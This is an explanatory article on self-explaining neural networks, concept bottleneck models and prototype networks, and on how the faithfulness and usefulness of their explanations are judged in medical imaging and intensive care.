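# Self-explaining neural networks that predict through concepts, and how clinicians judge their explanations

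## What it means for a model to explain itself, and why medicine asks for it

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph of a mole, into an output, such as a probability of cancer, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Developers supply thousands of examples with known answers rather than writing rules for the task. A training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the answers well. The finished network may be very accurate, but reading the weights reveals almost nothing about why a particular mole got a high score, so people call such a model a black box.

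Some researchers build networks that predict from a small set of concepts. A concept here is a property of the input that a person can name or recognise, such as "irregular margin" or "bone spur", and that the model uses as an intermediate value. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then predicts the diagnosis from them. A self-explaining neural network multiplies each concept value by a relevance score, which it computes separately for each input, and displays both. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced this relevance-weighted design in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). They argued that concepts make better units of explanation than pixels, giving the example of a doctor looking for a cancerous tumour, who checks early on whether the tissue is rugged, irregular or elongated.

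### One verdict, displayed three ways

Suppose a dermatologist photographs a suspicious mole and a network returns "melanoma, 87%". Melanoma causes most deaths from skin cancer, and early melanomas are hard to tell from harmless moles, so help is welcome. But the number gives the dermatologist little to work with. It is the probability the model assigns to the label, not a measure of how reliable the prediction is. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, warns that a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

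Now the software adds a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the photograph that most influenced the score. A common method, Grad-CAM, works backwards from the melanoma score to one of the network's last layers and estimates how much each region contributed. This is a post-hoc explanation, calculated after training for a model that wasn't built to explain itself. If the lower left of the mole lights up, the dermatologist may look there, find a worrying feature, and conclude that the network responded to it. That conclusion may be wrong, because the same patch might also contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, and the map doesn't show which of these mattered. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, call this the interpretability gap and point out that it invites confirmation bias, since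 doctors fill the gap with whatever they expected to find.

In the last version, the screen shows "melanoma: grey patterns, black dots at the edge, thick branched lines". Chanda and colleagues built a system like this. It predicts whether each characteristic on a list dermatologists already use is present, and infers melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma characteristics. The explanation is built in, because the diagnosis follows from the listed characteristics by a rule anyone can check. A dermatologist who sees no grey patterns can dispute that specific finding.

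Even in a self-explaining model, an ordinary neural network turns pixels into concepts such as "grey patterns", so only the last step can be inspected. One system can also combine built-in and post-hoc explanations. The regions of interest that Chanda and colleagues report for their model, for example, come from Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method.

An explanation that uses concepts can still be post-hoc rather than built into the model. TCAV, for example, is applied to a finished black box. It uses example images with and without some concept (spiky and smooth lung nodules, say) to find the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two groups. It then reports the fraction of cases in which moving those numbers in that direction raises the score for a diagnosis.

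Post-hoc methods dominate in practice. Chanda and colleagues cite a 2022 review that found post-hoc methods in 27 of 29 studies of explainable AI on magnified skin images. An obvious reason is that these methods take less work. Standard software can produce a heat map with no extra effort, whereas Chanda and colleagues needed 14 dermatologists to annotate 3,611 images.

### Faithful, plausible, stable

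In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of explanations that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

An explanation can seem plausible to a clinician without being faithful to the model, or be faithful without seeming plausible. For example, a network might learn to score moles by the ink surgeons draw around those they plan to remove. If the heat-map method used to explain it mostly traces strong edges, the map will highlight the mole's ragged border. A dermatologist who also finds the border worrying would accept this explanation and wrongly conclude that the network detects melanoma. A map that highlighted the ink would look absurd, but it would be far more useful because it would show what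 the network relies on.

The edge-tracing in this story has a real counterpart. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested explanation methods by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, all at once, in a cascade, or one layer at a time, and comparing the heat maps before and after. In a model with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a gradient explanation is the pair (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights has to change the explanation. A network with random weights has learned nothing about disease, so its map ought to look different from the trained network's, but for several widely used methods it looked much the same.

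Even if a heat map falls on the tumour and agrees with the radiologist's outline, the model may not have depended on those pixels. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) illustrates this with a public set of brain scans in which earlier researchers had shown that information from outside the tumour is enough to predict its type.

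Explanations should also be stable, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. Some methods do badly at this. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review of medical imaging studies, reports that the maps from two common techniques changed by more than 40% under minor disturbances of the image. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola made stability one of their requirements for any explanation. Stability is worth having, but it can't replace faithfulness, because a method that always traces the edges in an image is very stable even when the model doesn't rely on those edges.

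Jacovi and Goldberg argue that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that its built-in explanations are faithful, and that researchers should test this claim with the same methods they apply to post-hoc explanations. Their cautionary example is attention, a component of language models that some researchers had treated as showing the model's reasoning until others produced evidence against this. They also argue against a pass-or-fail standard, since any simplified account of a complicated model will fail somewhere, and ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is, for which models and which inputs. Medical imaging has been slow to adopt such measures. The 2026 review for radiologists cites a count of 490 deep-learning studies in radiology from 2016 to early 2021, of which 179 included some explanation method and one assessed the quality of the explanations with a formal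 measure.

### What people want explanations for

Developers want explanations that help them find a network's faults. Medical networks are prone to shortcuts, patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* gives the example of networks for detecting collapsed lung that responded to the chest drains used to treat it. Heat maps have exposed such shortcuts when the cue is visible in the image, though *RoentMod* (2025), which proposes synthetic X-rays as an alternative, notes that experts have to look through large sets of maps to find them. An explanation method can be wrong about many single images and still be useful for finding faults, as long as the suspicious pattern keeps appearing.

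A clinician wants to know whether to follow the model for the patient in the room. That is a harder demand, because a pattern across hundreds of cases doesn't help with a single one. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested whether heat maps could meet it, and found that the maps changed when the model moved to a different hospital but did not identify its errors. For one type of network, the link between a plausible map and a correct answer even reversed from one hospital to another, so a doctor who had learned to trust plausible maps at the first would be misled at the second. Part of the reason is that many image networks compute the score by averaging weighted feature values over the whole picture, and one popular kind of map displays those same weighted values before the averaging. Averaging the map therefore gives back the score, up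 to a constant, so the map can't provide an independent check on it.

A doctor or hospital may also owe an account afterwards to a patient, a colleague or a court. Faithfulness matters most here. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a risk prediction with an explanation and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may then be the worst case. It is disputed whether doctors need a model's explanation to show that they acted with due care. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, argue that they don't, and liken using an unexplained tool to using clinical practice guidelines.

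Success in one of these roles is poor evidence of success in another. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon make better decisions with it because they learn that highlighted punctuation signals a wrong answer. But the highlighted text played no part in producing the answers, so it would not help a developer find the model's faults, and it would mislead a court.

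### Rudin's case for readable models

Much of the later argument goes back to two papers. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, holds that where lives or liberty are at stake, people should use models they can understand from the start. She argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be entirely faithful, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the user can't tell which. When something breaks, there are two models to repair. Heat maps leave out too much even when they are correct. In her example, the heat maps showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" in a photograph of a dog look essentially the same.

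Rudin rejects the common objection that interpretable models must be less accurate, calling it a myth. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict re-arrest, takes more than 130 factors, but three short rules about age, sex and past offences performed about as well on data from one Florida county. In a project on power failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data and make larger gains. Rudin argues that such results are to be expected because a finite dataset usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and the more there are, the more likely it is that one is interpretable. She also suggests a rule that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, and a milder one that would make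 sellers report how well interpretable methods perform.

Most of this evidence comes from tables of meaningful variables, and Rudin acknowledges that images are harder. Her main image example is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are stored parts of training images. It is about as accurate as the black boxes it came from. Bird photographs differ from medical images, though, and *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) still describes a fundamental trade-off between performance and transparency. Supporting Rudin's position in medicine would take head-to-head comparisons with well-tuned black boxes on medical images, and evidence that the readable part of the model means what it appears to mean.

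### The case for validation first

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the weakness of post-hoc methods. They accept that explanations can be useful in the aggregate but see little value in them for a single patient. According to the summary of their argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), this is because users often can't tell whether an individual explanation is sensible and fall back on unsupported intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues propose thorough validation instead, both internal (on held-out cases from the same source as the training data) and external (on cases from elsewhere).

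Medicine already relies heavily on treatments whose workings aren't fully understood. Doctors prescribe paracetamol and metformin, for example, because trials and long use show that they work. The philosopher Alex John London, whom Blackman and Veerapen treat as the main representative of those who put accuracy first, adds that preferring a less accurate tool leads to avoidable illness and death. On this view, patients benefit more from a tool with a known error rate than from one that gives persuasive explanations.

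Opponents answer that a drug is more likely than a network to keep working in a new setting. One network for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images taken at a poorly lit hospital in Thailand. Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a complaint about training data, which open documentation would reveal, and that a model with a sensible explanation can fail in a new hospital too. That seems right, but Cinà and colleagues make a different objection that bears more closely on concept models. A doctor can judge whether a blood glucose value ought to count towards a prediction, but single pixels have no meaning, so nobody can check whether the network is responding to the same thing the doctor sees in a highlighted patch. Concept models are meant to describe images with values that a doctor can judge, as with blood glucose. The argument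 about single patients is much weaker if those values are sound, but otherwise it applies to concept models as well.

The validation-first position therefore needs evidence that validated accuracy holds at new hospitals, and that clinicians who see only a validated prediction decide as well as those who also see reasons. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, describe the right comparison for testing the second claim, which is to use the same predictions with and without explanations. Chanda and colleagues made this comparison for melanoma and found that explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and trust but did not significantly improve accuracy. On the wider question of whether medical AI must be explainable, Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over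 time.

### Kinds of evidence

Stan and colleagues insist that predictive accuracy, faithfulness, users' comprehension and benefit to patients are different properties, and that each has to be tested separately. Accuracy benchmarks can measure how much accuracy is lost by predicting through concepts, but a model may score well with concepts that don't mean what their names suggest, so the concept values have to be tested too. Experiments in which people correct a wrong concept show whether the correction improves the prediction. Clinicians' ratings measure how plausible the explanations seem. Reader studies, in which clinicians judge the same kind of cases with and without AI support, measure decisions, but under experimental conditions. Evidence of effects on patients has to come from hospitals.

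## Models that learn their own concepts and weigh them for each case

### From a linear model to a self-explaining network

Many clinical risk scores are linear models. Each measurement has a fixed weight, and the model adds up the weighted measurements: f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀, where the x's are the measurements, the θ's are the weights and θ₀ is a constant. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons why people can interpret such a model. The inputs are observed quantities, each weight shows how strongly its input raises or lowers the result, and the inputs' effects stay separate because the model only adds them. They build their self-explaining neural network (SENN) by generalizing this model step by step while trying to keep those properties.

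Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first let the coefficients of a linear model depend on the input. A neural network computes a new set for every case, so the model becomes f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, which multiplies each feature of the input by its coefficient and adds the results. Without further restrictions, this model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no easier to understand. Two almost identical photographs could get completely different coefficients, and each coefficient would then describe only one image. The researchers therefore require θ(x) to change slowly as x changes. The model then behaves like an ordinary linear model around each input, though inputs that are far apart can still get very different coefficients.

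The next step replaces raw inputs with concepts, because a weight on a single pixel is hard to interpret. A function h(x) turns the input into a short list of concept values, h₁(x) to hₖ(x), each measuring how strongly one concept is present. The coefficients now apply to these concepts and serve as their relevance scores. Designers can compute h with expert-built filters, sums over parts of the input, distances to stored examples, or a second neural network that learns its concepts from data.

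Lastly, a more general function g can take the place of the sum. The full definition is

f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x)),

with five conditions:

1. g handles each product θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) separately and adds up the results, so concepts don't interact at this stage.
2. Raising one of the products never lowers the output.
3. Close to any input, the relevance scores change by at most some constant times the change in the concept values.
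4. Each hᵢ(x) is something a person can interpret.
5. The number of concepts, k, is small.

The explanation of a prediction is a list that pairs each concept's value with its relevance score. A plain sum, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used in all their experiments, automatically satisfies the first two conditions. Training encourages the third. The last two depend on the designer's judgement, so the mathematics doesn't enforce the condition that matters most to a clinician, that the concepts mean something to a person.

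Some invented numbers show the arithmetic. A network with three concepts looks at a photograph of a mole:

| Concept | Value | Relevance score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The contributions add up to 1.9, which the standard formula 1/(1 + e⁻¹·⁹) converts to a melanoma probability of about 0.87. Concept 1 contributes nearly all of this total. Without it, the sum would be 0.1 and the probability about 0.52. Concept 2 counts against melanoma but is barely present. The table doesn't show why concept 1 has a relevance of 2.0 for this mole when it might have 0.5 for another. The relevance is computed by a neural network that people can't interpret, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately relied on this network for most of the model's power.

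### Keeping the relevance scores steady

Suppose a slightly different photograph of the same mole raises concept 1 from 0.9 to 1.0. If its relevance stays at 2.0, its contribution rises to 2.0, as a reader of the table would expect. But if its relevance drops to 1.5 at the same time, its contribution falls to 1.5, so the concept provides less evidence for melanoma even though its value has risen.

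Training needs a number that measures this fault. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola get one by asking how the model would behave if the relevance scores were constants. The output would then depend on the image only through the concept values z = h(x), and the chain rule of calculus would give

∇ₓf = ∇_z f · J(x).

Here ∇ₓf lists how fast the output changes with each pixel, and ∇_z f lists how fast it changes with each concept value. J(x), the Jacobian of h, is a table of how fast each concept value changes with each pixel. In a linear model ∇_z f is simply the list of coefficients. Putting θ(x) in its place gives a condition that software can check, ∇f(x) ≈ θ(x)ᵀJ(x), and the stability penalty is the size of the mismatch:

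L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖.

When g is a plain sum, the product rule splits the true gradient into θ(x)ᵀJ(x), which comes from changes in the concept values, and a remainder, which comes from changes in the relevance scores. The mismatch is this remainder. A penalty of zero therefore means that small changes to the image affect the output only through the concepts. This is a stand-in for the third condition and somewhat weaker, because changes in several relevance scores can cancel out in the sum.

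The penalty also does not stabilize the concept values themselves. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) found small, deliberately chosen changes to an image that did not change the prediction but drastically altered the concept values, and therefore the explanation.

### Concepts that nobody supplied

When experts can't provide concepts, a SENN learns them together with everything else. Training minimises three terms at once:

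L_y(f(x), y) + λL_θ(f) + ξL_h(x, x̂).

L_y is the classification loss, which is high when the prediction f(x) disagrees with the correct label y. L_θ is the stability penalty, and λ sets how much accuracy the designer is willing to give up for stability. L_h is a reconstruction loss. An additional network, the decoder, reconstructs the input from the concept values alone, and L_h measures how much the reconstruction, x̂, differs from the original. Without this term, the concept values could merely encode the label, with one concept for each label, and the explanation would only repeat the prediction. L_h forces them to retain information about what the image looks like.

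Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want learned concepts to meet three requirements. The concepts should preserve the relevant information, which the reconstruction term encourages. They should overlap little, so training pushes most concept values towards zero, leaving a few concepts to describe each image. People should also be able to understand the concepts immediately. No term in the loss corresponds to this requirement, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola admit is more subjective.

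Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola interpret the concepts after training. For each concept, the software finds the few training examples with the highest values and shows them in a grid, and the viewer looks for what they have in common. On handwritten digits, one concept's grid contained mostly 7s, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took it to stand for diagonal strokes. Another concept's grid contained mostly stylised 2s. On small colour photographs, the concepts came out as dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. One of these helped to explain why the network labelled a deer as a ship, apparently because the background was blue. That is useful to a developer, but people supplied the interpretations "diagonal strokes" and "blue background", and nothing in the network confirms them. The concept with the grid of 7s could equally stand for a horizontal bar at the top or an open left side.

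### What the 2018 experiments measured

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested the design on MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits), several small tables from the UCI repository, including one on breast cancer, and COMPAS data. The COMPAS labels were the commercial risk scores, so the network learned to imitate the company's algorithm rather than to predict re-arrest. The network learned concepts only in the image experiments, while for all the tables the input columns served directly as concepts, h(x) = x.

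The comparison methods were seven post-hoc techniques. Three of them (LIME, SHAP and occlusion) treat the network as a black box and measure how its output changes when parts of the input are changed. The other four (saliency maps, gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation) work backwards through the network's layers.

To measure faithfulness, they removed one feature at a time, recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and calculated how well these drops correlated with the relevance scores. They report that SENN did better than LIME and SHAP. Removing a feature from an ordinary image network awkwardly requires painting over pixels with black or grey, whereas in a SENN it only takes setting one relevance score to zero. The test is rather easy for SENN, though, because switching off a concept in an additive model lowers the score by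 exactly that concept's contribution, so some agreement is built in. A high correlation shows that the last step works as displayed, but not that a concept responds to what people think it does.

The stability measure was a worst case. For each input x, they searched nearby inputs x′ for the largest value of

‖explanation(x) − explanation(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖,

that is, the biggest change in explanation for a given change in concepts. For the post-hoc methods the denominator was the change in the raw input. SENN did substantially better than every other method. In one illustration, a little random noise on a digit changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.0001, while the post-hoc explanations changed visibly. The gap may even be an understatement, because the search for bad cases was much cruder for the post-hoc methods, with 40 attempts per input for LIME and 200 for the others.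 With learned concepts, however, the measure has a flaw that favours SENN. It counts only the relevance scores as the explanation and divides by the change in concept values, so a network whose concept values swing wildly gets a better result.

Making the explanations more stable reduced accuracy only slightly on these tasks. On MNIST, the network classified 99.11% of test digits correctly with no penalty (λ = 0) and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tried (λ = 1). On the breast cancer and COMPAS datasets, a heavier penalty generally increased stability and lowered accuracy, but some penalty often improved accuracy, probably because it made the network less likely to fit noise. SENN reached 82.02% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression, a standard linear method.

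These problems are easy compared with those in medical imaging. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, found it unclear whether the approach would work on more complicated tasks. No clinician took part in the experiments, and the only evidence that people can understand the explanations is Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's own reading of the grids.

### Reproductions and later variants

Accuracy has been easier to reproduce than good explanations. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a reproduction with published code, reached 98.9% on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS, close to the original results. But it found that the model rarely produced good explanations, and that enforcing stability reduced accuracy more than the original paper had reported.

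*Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, another attempt to improve the design, traces the problem to how the network learns its concepts. SENN uses an autoencoder, which pairs the concept network with a decoder and is trained to retain whatever helps rebuild the image. Much of that, such as the slant of someone's handwriting, is irrelevant to the label. Nothing forces the autoencoder to keep separate properties in separate concepts, or to give similar images similar concept values. The paper proposes a two-stage network. One part captures style, such as rotation, so that the concepts don't have to, and a different kind of autoencoder arranges the concept values more smoothly. Accuracy stayed about the same, and when the researchers added noise to the concept values and decoded them, the resulting digits were easier to recognise than the original SENN's. They could not show that the concepts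 overlapped any less.

*Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra, 2025) summarizes two other variants that work on the concepts. It reports that C-SENN trains on contrasts between examples to separate concepts, and that Q-SENN restricts the links between features and concepts to a few all-or-nothing connections, which improved both accuracy and readability on complex image tasks. Nowosadko and colleagues used the raw inputs instead of learned concepts, which they call "often dubious". They could do so because their problem, assigning phones to base stations, has 13 inputs that already mean something, such as signal strength. Their network performed about as well as a black box of similar size, and performance fell as they increased the stability penalty.

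Text offers another way to make concepts understandable, because readers don't have to guess what a phrase such as "the good soup" refers to, whereas pixels have no such ready-made units. *SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) classifies sentences using the phrases in them as concepts. The model scores each phrase by comparing the prediction with and without it, and retrieves similar phrases from the training data. Its accuracy matched or slightly exceeded that of the underlying language models on nearly all of the five datasets tested, and human judges found its explanations more understandable than those of standard methods.

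### A version for intensive care

Kumar, Yu and colleagues (2021) adapted the design for medicine in *Self-explaining Neural Network with Concept-based Explanations for ICU Mortality Prediction*. They used records of 22,944 intensive-care admissions to a Boston hospital, 2,043 of which ended in death. Each hour, their network uses laboratory results, vital signs and background information to predict whether the patient will die within 24 hours.

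The concepts are six scores from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which doctors already use to grade failure of the lungs, heart and circulation, liver, kidneys, nervous system and blood clotting. One branch of the network predicts the worst value each score will reach over the next day, and a second computes a relevance score for each organ. The network multiplies each predicted value by that organ's relevance score and bases its prediction on the sum of the products. The training data include the true organ scores, so the network doesn't have to learn its own concepts, which makes it a cross between a SENN and a concept bottleneck model.

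For one patient, who died 80 hours after admission, the display showed the most weight on expected liver failure for the first 20 hours and then on the kidneys. The weights on the lungs and nervous system also increased as the predicted risk rose. Unlike a grid of digits, this display can be read at a glance by an intensive-care doctor.

The model of Kumar and colleagues lacks some of what makes a SENN self-explaining, though. Its training loss has terms for mortality, the organ scores and filling in missing measurements, but no stability penalty, so the relevance scores can jump from one hour to the next. The relevance scores also lie between 0 and 1, so a concept can never lower the predicted risk of death. The formula as printed has no constant term either, and a sum of products that are never negative can't yield a probability below one half, which would be strange for a group in which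 about nine in ten patients survived. The missing constant wouldn't affect how the model ranks patients, but it does matter to anyone reading the probability.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the explanations do not reduce performance, but their evidence is mixed. The model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who dies above a random patient who survives, was about 0.91, against 0.92 for the same network without concepts, and the difference was not statistically significant. The area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how many of the alarms are correct, is a stricter measure when deaths are rare. The paper reports it inconsistently. The text gives nearly equal values of 0.224 and 0.227, while the plotted curves show 0.348 with concepts and 0.406 without, a drop of about a seventh.

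The researchers define an interpretable model as one whose explanations clinicians generally accept as understandable, useful and plausible, but they didn't show the explanations to any clinicians. They point out that a named concept can mislead. Bilirubin, the blood marker used for the liver score, also rises when red blood cells break down or the gallbladder is diseased, so the model may display "liver failure" when the cause is outside the liver.

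### Prototype networks: this looks like that

A prototype network learns concepts differently, with each concept value measuring the image's similarity to a stored part of a training image. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known version, ProtoPNet, the bird classifier that Rudin uses as an example, in *This Looks Like That*. They compare its method to a radiologist matching a suspected tumour against typical tumour images.

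An ordinary image network first converts the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each holding a list of numbers that describes one patch of the picture. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network calculates the squared distance d² between the prototype and every cell, and converts it to a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score is large when the two lists nearly match and approaches zero as they move apart. The network keeps only the best-matching cell's score for each prototype, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results for each class. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.499 against a stored woodpecker head, and its wing scored 4.392 against a stored wing.

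Training has three stages, which can repeat:

- The image network and the prototypes learn together, while the weights stay fixed at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for the others. Besides the classification loss, one term pulls each image towards at least one prototype of its own class, and another pushes it away from the prototypes of other classes.
- The software replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training image of the same class. From then on, the patch on the screen corresponds to the numbers the network uses. Chen and colleagues prove that if this moves the prototypes only a little, predictions that were correct and reasonably confident stay the same.
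- The final weights adjust, with a penalty that drives the negative ones towards zero. This discourages reasoning by elimination, where a bird belongs to one species because it doesn't look like another.

In SENN terms, the similarities are the concept values and the weights are the relevance scores. The weights are the same for every image, so the stability condition holds automatically. The drawback is a longer list of concepts. Chen and colleagues used 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of 200 bird species, while a SENN has a handful of concepts.

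On cropped photographs from the bird collection, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 2.9 percentage points above that of the same image network without prototypes (78.0% against 75.1%) to 3.5 points below (78.0% against 81.5%). Adding together the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, about level with some of the best black boxes of the time, but a user would then have three times as many comparisons to read.

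### A concept without a name

ProtoPNet's explanations show that one image patch looks like another, but not in what respect. Two patches showing wings may match in colour, shape or texture, or in how blurred the background is. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) introduced a method to address this by explaining the prototypes after training. The method adds post-hoc explanations to a model that was promoted as not needing them.

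In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on such networks and found that the number and quality of the prototypes were the main obstacle to the networks' use. Showing several example patches for each prototype makes the pattern clearer, but the viewer still has to infer what the pattern is. The patches are rectangles that often contain more than one feature, which makes it easy for people to pick the one they were expecting. The network's similarity scores can also differ from people's judgments. In one bird classifier, pairs of patches that people might not consider alike scored between 0.960 and 0.993.

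These problems seem to be worse with medical images. Elhadri and colleagues describe prototypes that are irrelevant to the diagnosis or duplicate one another, and displayed patches that don't line up with the region the network responded to. But one network for detecting ankle fractures learned prototypes that correspond to a fracture type surgeons already distinguish. Someone has to discover such a match by inspecting the learned concepts afterwards. Researchers have since tried prototype explanations on clinicians who were estimating fetal age or reading breast ultrasound.

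SENNs with learned concepts have the same weakness, since a grid of top examples also leaves the viewer to work out what they share. Two dermatologists could look at the same nine moles, form different ideas of what concept 1 is, and both find the explanation plausible. Neither could say that the network was wrong about this patient, because nobody can check a value of 0.9 for an unnamed property against the skin. Concept bottleneck models avoid the guessing by having experts name the concepts before training, but somebody has to label those concepts in the training data.

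## Models that predict concepts named by experts

Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee by looking for bone spurs, a narrowed joint space and a few other signs. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict those signs, then use them to predict the grade. Researchers had already built recognisers for faces and animals on named attributes in 2009, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues described a simple way to turn almost any modern network into a concept bottleneck model (CBM). Developers resize one of its layers to hold one number per concept, and add a term to the training loss that pulls each number towards the label experts gave that concept.

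### From image to concepts to diagnosis

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a concept predictor g turns the input x into a list of concept values, ĉ = g(x), and a label predictor f turns that list into the prediction, ŷ = f(ĉ). The input can affect the prediction only through ĉ, which is why the concept layer is called a bottleneck.

Every training example needs an image, a diagnosis and a label for each concept. For the knees, Koh and colleagues had 36,369 data points, with ten concepts that radiologists had graded on each X-ray. Their other task was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The bird labels were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings", including crows whose wings were hidden. A concept predictor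 trained on such labels partly learns what is typical of a species rather than what the photograph shows.

Once trained, the model needs no more concept labels. Koh and colleagues think the initial labeling effort may be acceptable in medicine, because getting another training case can require an invasive procedure, while a doctor who is already looking at an image can add a few labels with little extra work.

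Some invented numbers show how the model works in use. A CBM for mammograms has three concepts. For one patient, the concept predictor gives 0.9 for irregular margin, 0.2 for spiculation (fine lines radiating from the mass) and 0.1 for benign calcification. The label predictor is linear, with weights of 1.5, 2.5 and −2.0 and a constant of −1.0:

1.5 × 0.9 + 2.5 × 0.2 − 2.0 × 0.1 − 1.0 = 0.65

The formula used earlier for the mole turns this into a malignancy probability of about 0.66. A radiologist sees obvious spiculation in the image and sets that value to 1. The software keeps the other two values and recalculates, which raises the sum to 2.65 and the probability to about 0.93. Changing a concept's value in this way is called an intervention. The radiologist can also use interventions to test what the prediction depends on. For example, with spiculation back at 0.2 and irregular margin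 set to 0, the probability would be about 0.33.

Unlike the relevance scores of a SENN, these weights are the same for every patient, so a hospital could inspect them once, before using the model. This works only if the label predictor is simple. Koh and colleagues used a linear predictor for the birds but a small three-layer network for the knees. A user of the knee model can change a concept and see how the grade changes, but has no table of weights to read. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on CBMs and finds that linear label predictors are by far the most common. Other CBMs use logical rules, small neural networks, networks that work on a graph of related concepts, or language models.

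Corrections are more complicated when the label predictor receives logits instead of probabilities, as it did in most of the bird models. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), so 0.2 becomes about −1.4, but 0 and 1 become negative and positive infinity. Koh and colleagues instead set a concept's logit to the 95th percentile of its values in the training data to mark it as present, and to the 5th percentile to mark it as absent. They admit that this choice is arbitrary, and the corrected prediction depends on it.

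A low concept value can also be hard to interpret. Knab and colleagues point out that a value near zero may mean there is little evidence for the concept, there is evidence against it, or its status is unknown. A radiologist who sees "spiculation 0.2" can't tell whether the edge of the mass is smooth or hidden behind dense tissue.

The weights also do not show what would happen if a doctor treated the finding. Koh and colleagues imagine that swelling accompanies severe arthritis but does not cause it. Correcting the model's value for swelling could then improve its prediction, even though reducing the patient's swelling would do nothing for the arthritis.

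### Three training schemes

The same two-part network can come out of training with concept values that mean rather different things, depending on which loss each part minimises. L_C measures the error in the concepts and L_Y the error in the diagnosis, and both are summed over the training cases:

| Scheme | Concept predictor g minimises | Label predictor f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) |
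| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c), and then stays fixed | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c) | the same sum, at the same time |

In independent training, the label predictor learns only from the experts' concept labels, so its weight for spiculation reflects how spiculation, as radiologists record it, relates to cancer. The drawback is that the label predictor is trained on zeros and ones but in use receives estimates such as 0.2 and 0.9, some of them wrong.

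In sequential training, the concept predictor learns from the concept labels alone, but the label predictor can adapt to the concept predictor's faults. Suppose the predicted value for spiculation rarely exceeds 0.5, even in obvious cases. The label predictor will compensate with a large weight, and its prediction will then overshoot when a radiologist enters a 1. Knab and colleagues describe the general problem that users don't know what values the concept predictor normally produces.

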